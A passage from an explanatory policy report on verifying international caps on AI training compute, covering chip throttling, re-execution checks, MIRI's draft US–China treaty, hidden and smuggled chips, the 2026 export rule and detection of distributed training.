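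The design is meant for models larger than today's biggest, so it is a poor fit for a low compute cap. At the speed Lucid assumes, a single group does about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If the model fitted in its memory, the group could reach 10^24 FLOP in 40 days, or 10^25 in about 13 months, without exchanging anything with the other groups. Like RAND's Fixed Set, throttling slows a run without capping its total compute, so the verifier would need some other way to see what each group was doing.

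Unlike taps and re-execution, throttling keeps working when the developer stops cooperating, as long as nobody tampers with the equipment. It also gives the verifier no access to the model or to customers' data. However, the developer would have to reorganise its systems, because the groups could only run inference. When a model searched the web or ran a program, other machines would have to do that work.

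### Tested parts and untested systems

Researchers have tested several of these components separately, but nobody has shown a complete system working in a large AI data centre against an operator determined to defeat it.

| Component | Tested or in use | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | experiments on single chips | use across a cluster whose operator adapts to them |
| Exact re-execution | inference on several Nvidia chip types | fast repeats, and exact repeats of large training runs |
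| Network taps | commercial versions in stock exchanges and telecommunications | versions that rival governments could rely on in AI data centres |
| Isolated rooms | simpler systems for examining nuclear warheads | rooms that can repeat AI work |
| Memory checks | early experiments | routine checks of whole clusters |
| Throttled groups | the standard network equipment they would use | the combined design, which Lucid was preparing to prototype |

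The history of nuclear verification suggests the remaining work may be slow. Cankaya notes that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The isolated rooms are meant to avoid that problem.

Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get round the technical checks until there has been substantial further research. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country determined to keep its employees quiet.

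### Reinforcement learning

Throttling works because pretraining requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas inference requires very little. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is an awkward mixture of the two. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference.

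*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification methods, argues that limits on communication might do little to slow reinforcement learning. Declared chips could generate the model's attempts at tasks while a much smaller, undeclared site used them to update the model. Even if a compute cap counted the attempts as training, it would be hard to enforce, because the verifier would first have to discover that they weren't ordinary customer requests.

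According to the essay, the verification prototypes of the time would probably have failed against this. But with current algorithms, any one of three stronger measures would probably make such training impractical.

One target is to account for more than 95% of the computing on declared chips. The author assumes that a country might keep about 5% of its compute at secret sites, so hiding less than another 5% on declared chips would gain it little. The example account above left 7% unexplained, and the best result from Kimpson and colleagues left 5.9% of capacity open. These two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that the target is close but not yet met.

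Another is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that an updated model can't arrive over a slow connection before the next wipe. This looks much less practical, because Cankaya estimates that a verified wipe of a group's working memory takes tens of minutes, which would leave no time to serve customers.

The verifier could also reproduce outputs so precisely that hidden data could make up no more than 0.01% of the traffic, compared with about 1% in the prototypes the essay describes. Exact re-execution should help a great deal, although the verifier would also have to deal with other irregularities in the traffic, such as its timing.

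In a later note, the author was more hopeful, judging that verification technology developers could have such measures ready at short notice and expecting prototypes of some within months. The essay estimates that the measures could gain at least a year, because companies would need time to find training methods that avoid the limits. This estimate does not cover the case where AI systems are by then inventing new algorithms quickly.

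Lucid Computing says its claims do not cover reinforcement learning within a single group, and it would add re-execution later to cover it. Until then, throttling would mainly prevent developers from pretraining larger models, but they could keep improving their existing models.

### False alarms between rivals

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work on one chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even one a hundred times lower would mean 270 false alarms a day.

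Looking at many chips together would help. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, and a hidden run on 1,000 chips would stand out. This works only if the false alarms are independent, and a software update could change the power use of every chip at once and look just like a large hidden run. In one of Kimpson's tests, a detector built without data from idle chips was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

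Re-execution would also produce false alarms. If harmless faults caused a mismatch in one check in 100,000, a verifier doing 3,000 checks a day at each of 100 sites would get an average of three false alarms a day.

A mismatch could come from cheating, a hardware error or a mistake in the verifier's software, and the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which. Cankaya warns that the checks stop deterring anyone if a cheater can blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, and that the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The two sides would need to test the system together to learn which faults are normal, and agree in advance on how to investigate the rest. Cankaya doesn't specify the details of that procedure.

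Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. It could then check the suspicious site more intensively, and then ask for more intrusive access, up to reading the developer's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The enforcing governments could also impose a partial penalty, so that a country could not avoid punishment for a large violation by spreading it over many doubtful incidents.

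A government might abuse the later steps by exaggerating a suspicion to see a rival's code or interrupt its work. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, pausing a site with 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. That is a small price for preventing a dangerous training run, but an honest operator would not tolerate such pauses often.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chips to stay off if its verification body decided that the available methods could not give enough assurance about them.

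## A proposed US–China treaty cap and the problem of undeclared chips

Inspectors can require unverifiable chips to stay off only if they know where the chips are. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They believe that building a superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would sign first because they lead the field, and would then bring in other countries. No government has adopted the draft.

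A government that signed the treaty could report every declared site truthfully and train a forbidden model at an undeclared one. Inspectors would find that the declared compute matched the reports, while U, the uncounted use, could be very large. This makes the treaty the hardest case for a compute cap, since no cloud company or court has power over the United States or China.

### The limits in the draft

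| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | needs a report beforehand and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | no oversight |
| Cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | must be in a declared and monitored facility |
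| Register of these clusters | due within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | needs 14 days' notice and approval |

The cap is far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 500 times that amount. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Countries could keep using existing models. Many of these are openly available and nobody can recall them, so the lower limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving them substantially.

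Developers can't reduce their count by switching to less precise numbers, because the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or every operation in the format the chips used, whichever is higher. In the draft's table, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, while the 10,000-chip reference cluster takes about three. The draft's time is shorter because it assumes 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs roughly twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 50% utilisation instead of 40%. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap on the draft's assumptions and five on the reference cluster's.

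Very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the registration rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses. A new Coalition Technical Body could propose changes to them. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, but either the United States or China could veto a lasting change.

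The draft also restricts research that would make training much cheaper. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. These rules would keep the number of untracked chips from growing, but would do nothing about chips already hidden.

### Who can order an inspection

The cap would be close to an enforced quota at declared sites. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, and the technical body could order a pause if the model looked dangerous.

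Elsewhere, a country that suspects another of cheating first notifies it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host has to grant access within 24 hours of the order, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.

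However, the order has to come from the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so the suspected country can block the inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. As the draft is worded, a formal finding that China or the United States had broken the treaty would also need the accused country's consent. This veto power looks like a serious flaw, though both governments might refuse to sign a treaty that exposed them to inspections they could not block.

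The draft also lets a country with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project act on its own, normally beginning with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack or destroy the chips by military force. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The treaty's council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so either the US or China could block criticism of its own attack.

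Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents. But Iran did not have nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States is much less believable, so the deterrent is weakest against the two countries with the most chips.

The procedure may also be too slow for a large run. The 10,000-chip cluster would pass the cap in three days, before the accused had to explain anything. A country could also leave openly. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, during which the other parties may act to ensure that the departing country can't build superintelligence. A government set on leaving might ignore the notice period, since the rule relies on cooperation.

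### Iraq before 1991

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a true but incomplete declaration before. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared nuclear material at its Tuwaitha research centre. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked this material and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had run some of it at sites it never declared and some in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

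The inspectors had done their assigned job of verifying that the declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was where Iraq said it was. They had little means of verifying that it was complete, with nothing missing from the list. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information to compare. A country that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the factories that make enrichment equipment. If a factory has produced parts for more centrifuges than the country has declared, inspectors know to ask where the others went. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice for other buildings at a site they are already inspecting.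 They may also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared material.

The draft treaty would do something similar with records of chip production, chip sales and electricity use. But environmental sampling has no good equivalent for AI training, because enriched uranium leaves particles behind for years, while a training run leaves no trace in a building once the operator has removed the chips and storage.

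The protocol also binds only countries that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Detection does not guarantee a remedy either. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It eventually left and built nuclear weapons.

### How much compute could be undeclared

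A verifier would need to know how many hidden chips are enough for a secret training run of a given size. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, the verifier would have to be sure that no more than about 80 hidden H100s were working together. For 10^25 FLOP the limit is about 800, and for 10^26 about 8,000.

Scher and colleagues' only estimate of smuggling is that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. They cite no source, and the tenfold range shows how little anyone outside the trade knows. Eighty chips would be less than a thousandth of the low figure.

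Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, however. A Chinese company may have bought them in breach of American law and installed them in an ordinary commercial data centre that the Chinese government could easily declare. If only one in ten went to a secret state project, that project would have 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which could do about 130 to 1,300 times the treaty's cap in a year. Any chips that China makes itself would add to this total, and American sales records would not show them.

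The next table combines training times at 40% utilisation with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | may be quite difficult |
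| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | likely to be challenging |

The cap is therefore too low to verify with confidence. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips can exceed it in under a year, and nobody knows whether intelligence services would find them. If 10,000 chips is the smallest cluster those services could reliably detect, the limit they could enforce against a secret site is closer to 10^26 FLOP a year than to 10^24.

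### The November 2026 export rule

American export controls are already meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. The Commerce Department relaxed one of them in January 2026. According to the Federal Register, it replaced its presumption against selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review, if sellers met certain conditions. In May the department reminded exporters that sales to foreign branches of Chinese companies also needed a licence, as they had since 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

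The November rule deals with chips that never enter China. In its announcement, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), described the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from an international law firm, the rule took effect on 19 November and has two main parts for data centres:

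- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient qualifies as a US-headquartered company. The exporter must report the exempt sales.

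CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose the five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences, and data centres have to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

CyberScoop also describes reports that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, arranged $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips. If one in ten was diverted, those 40,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours.

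The rule makes the seller and the data centre responsible for the customer, much as a cloud provider would be under a know-your-customer law. It should reduce the supply of untraceable chips if the department can enforce it. But export controls can also make chips harder to count under a treaty, because buyers who break export law have a strong incentive to destroy the kind of record that a legal sale would leave and a verifier could later use. Under the draft treaty, the United States would normally approve chip sales to China, because both countries would be monitoring where the chips went.

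### Finding a hidden data centre

An H100 draws about 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling double that, a site with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, one with 10,000 needs 14, and one with 1,000 needs 1.4. The largest sites give off heat that thermal cameras can detect, and they need substations and transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Builders could bury the power lines, but satellites would probably see the digging.

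High power use is only a reason to look more closely at a site, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use as much electricity as large data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit all the smelters to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. At 1.4 megawatts, inspectors would have to rule out an enormous number of ordinary buildings.

They rate how useful each source of evidence would be to foreign verifiers, by the size of the cluster:

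| Evidence | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very | very | somewhat | little |
| Electricity use | very | very | little | little |
| Chip supply records | very | very | very | very |
| Whistleblowers | very | very | very | very |
| Interviews and other human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Watching the black market | little | very | very | very |

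These ratings are judgements that no one has tested by trying to find real hidden clusters. Below about 1,000 chips, the useful evidence comes from paperwork and people, which a government can control much better than it can control a satellite. The high rating for supply records also seems generous, because Scher and colleagues consider the same records only somewhat useful to the country's own authorities for clusters of 100 chips.

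Keeping people quiet would be harder in some ways, because engineers, electricians, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers all learn something about a data centre. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and cancel any contract that forbids them to report. But a government running a secret project can choose its staff carefully and threaten their relatives, and asylum is of little use to someone who can't leave the country.

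Scher and colleagues want authorities to register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and down to 16 within two years. Under the draft's assumptions, clusters of those sizes would reach the cap in about 1.2 days, 12 days, 117 days and two years, so the search would finish just in time at each size if it went to plan. The two-year target conflicts with the treaty text, which requires countries to register every cluster above 16 chips within 120 days.

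Random inspections would be a poor substitute for good intelligence. Suppose a country has 1,000 suspicious buildings and ten of them contain hidden chips. Twenty inspections chosen at random would find at least one of the ten about 18% of the time. If intelligence first cut the list to 50 buildings that included all ten, the chance would be over 99%.

### Training spread across small sites

A determined developer might avoid having any large site. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, uses a simulator based on published experiments in distributed training to examine whether someone could train a model above the legal thresholds on chips scattered among sites that are each too small to require registration. The simulator assumes that no site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and that the regulator is actively looking for them.

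Such a developer would have more time than one training today. A run that lasts too long gets overtaken by a later run with better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. Rahman uses an earlier formula for the longest sensible run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

With continuous yearly growth rates from the current, unregulated industry, this gives about four and a half months. Rahman estimates two years under a treaty that slowed all three rates. A successful treaty would give a cheat more time to train, although the longer run would also give others more time to discover it.

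| Training total | Rule with that threshold | Estimated hardware cost | Equivalent total at a single, well-planned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | draft treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The treaty's figure is slightly above 10^24 because the cheapest arrangement in the simulation overshot the target. Neither the EU nor California limits cluster size, so the other two costs would apply only if a rule like the treaty's existed there. All three costs include hardware but not electricity, staff or secrecy.

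Costs rise steeply because scattered chips waste a larger share of their computation as their number grows. At 10^26 FLOP, the developer would get a model only about as good as one from a normal run with a fifth of the compute, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4, so Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models seems too strong.

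The low end is much more certain than the high end. As of April 2026, the largest published run of this kind was Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the treaty's cap. Most of the efficiency estimates come from models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies training in parallel, and the simulation extends them to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman also assumes the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs.

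MIRI has changed the draft in response. The draft's registration rule originally measured only a cluster's speed, so it missed clusters with modest speed but unusually large memory, which suit distributed training well. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the rule now also covers memory, which nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run. Rahman's later paper estimates that the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise by roughly 50%, from $31 million to about $46 million. The estimate for a run at the treaty's cap would stay at $1.6 million, because the cheapest arrangement in the simulation already complies with the memory limit.

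Rahman then rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| Limit on unregistered memory | medium | medium | low | yes |
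| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Limits on internet speed | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |

Distributed training wastes compute, so it needs more chips in total, which a registry can help detect. It also needs more staff because it uses more sites, and any of them could become informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman would extend these rewards to people who report unauthorised training. Investigators can also trace spending, since a private company can hardly spend billions on chips unnoticed.

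None of the six measures gets a high rating against a government, but Rahman argues that together they would restore the ability to catch one that cheats. If three measures each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year and worked independently, the combined chance would be 78% in one year and 95% in two. But a government that falsifies its chip registry will probably also intimidate informants and refuse inspections, so the measures would tend to fail together.

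MIRI is more confident in its blog post, where it considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, partly because technicians would have to visit each of tens of thousands of sites. Rahman estimates that even a 10^26 FLOP run would need fewer than 5,000 sites, and a 10^24 FLOP run only a handful. The number of sites is therefore a good reason to expect a frontier-scale run to be discovered, but a weak one for a run just over the treaty's cap.

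### Would anyone catch the cheating in time?

The low cap is the best reply to these doubts. Ten thousand hidden chips, about the number at which intelligence services could probably find them, would perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is 130 times the cap but only a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. A project small enough to stay hidden could therefore break the treaty and still fall short of the models companies had already released, as long as algorithms did not improve much.

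A secret project would also need experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Even without finding any chips, governments could keep track of many of these people and ask questions if a group of them stopped appearing in public.

But algorithms improve, so reaching a given capability takes less compute each year. In the 2026 conference version of the draft, Scher and colleagues put the yearly fall at a factor of three, the low end of the range Barnett cites. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and training it would then need no approval. If the treaty's research ban slowed progress to Rahman's assumed 50% a year, the same fall would take about 11 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the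 network design behind today's language models, may have cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research ban, which is harder to verify than its limits on chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing. They propose that officials from both countries interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

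Many governments and companies would find this very intrusive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares such inspectors to those at banks and nuclear plants, and argues that they could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The argument is convincing for laboratories and data centres the inspectors can enter, but not for sites they don't know about. The draft would also allow foreign inspectors less access to military and intelligence facilities, where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

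Declaring sites also carries a military risk. The register would show each country where its rival's declared large AI data centres are, and Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable. A government that feared an attack might leave some chips undeclared even if it had no plans to break the cap. Its rival could not tell this from preparation for a forbidden training run.

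Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they argue that racing towards superintelligence poses greater risks overall. They also accept that a covert state project might succeed. Leaders who suspected one would have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

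The most immediate obstacle is a lack of political will. The draft's supporters agree that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and the November export rule treats China as a rival that should be denied chips. Amodei, who wants the United States to seek coordination with China, concedes that a verifiable limit on both countries may be unattainable. MIRI replies that support for a policy often looks impossible until a crisis or near miss changes people's minds.

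MIRI's plan would therefore begin with both countries tracking their own chips and sharing limited information. They would then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Tracking chips early is worthwhile even if the treaty never follows, because every untracked sale makes a later count less reliable. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but that governments may build them once they see how much military and political power AI could bring.
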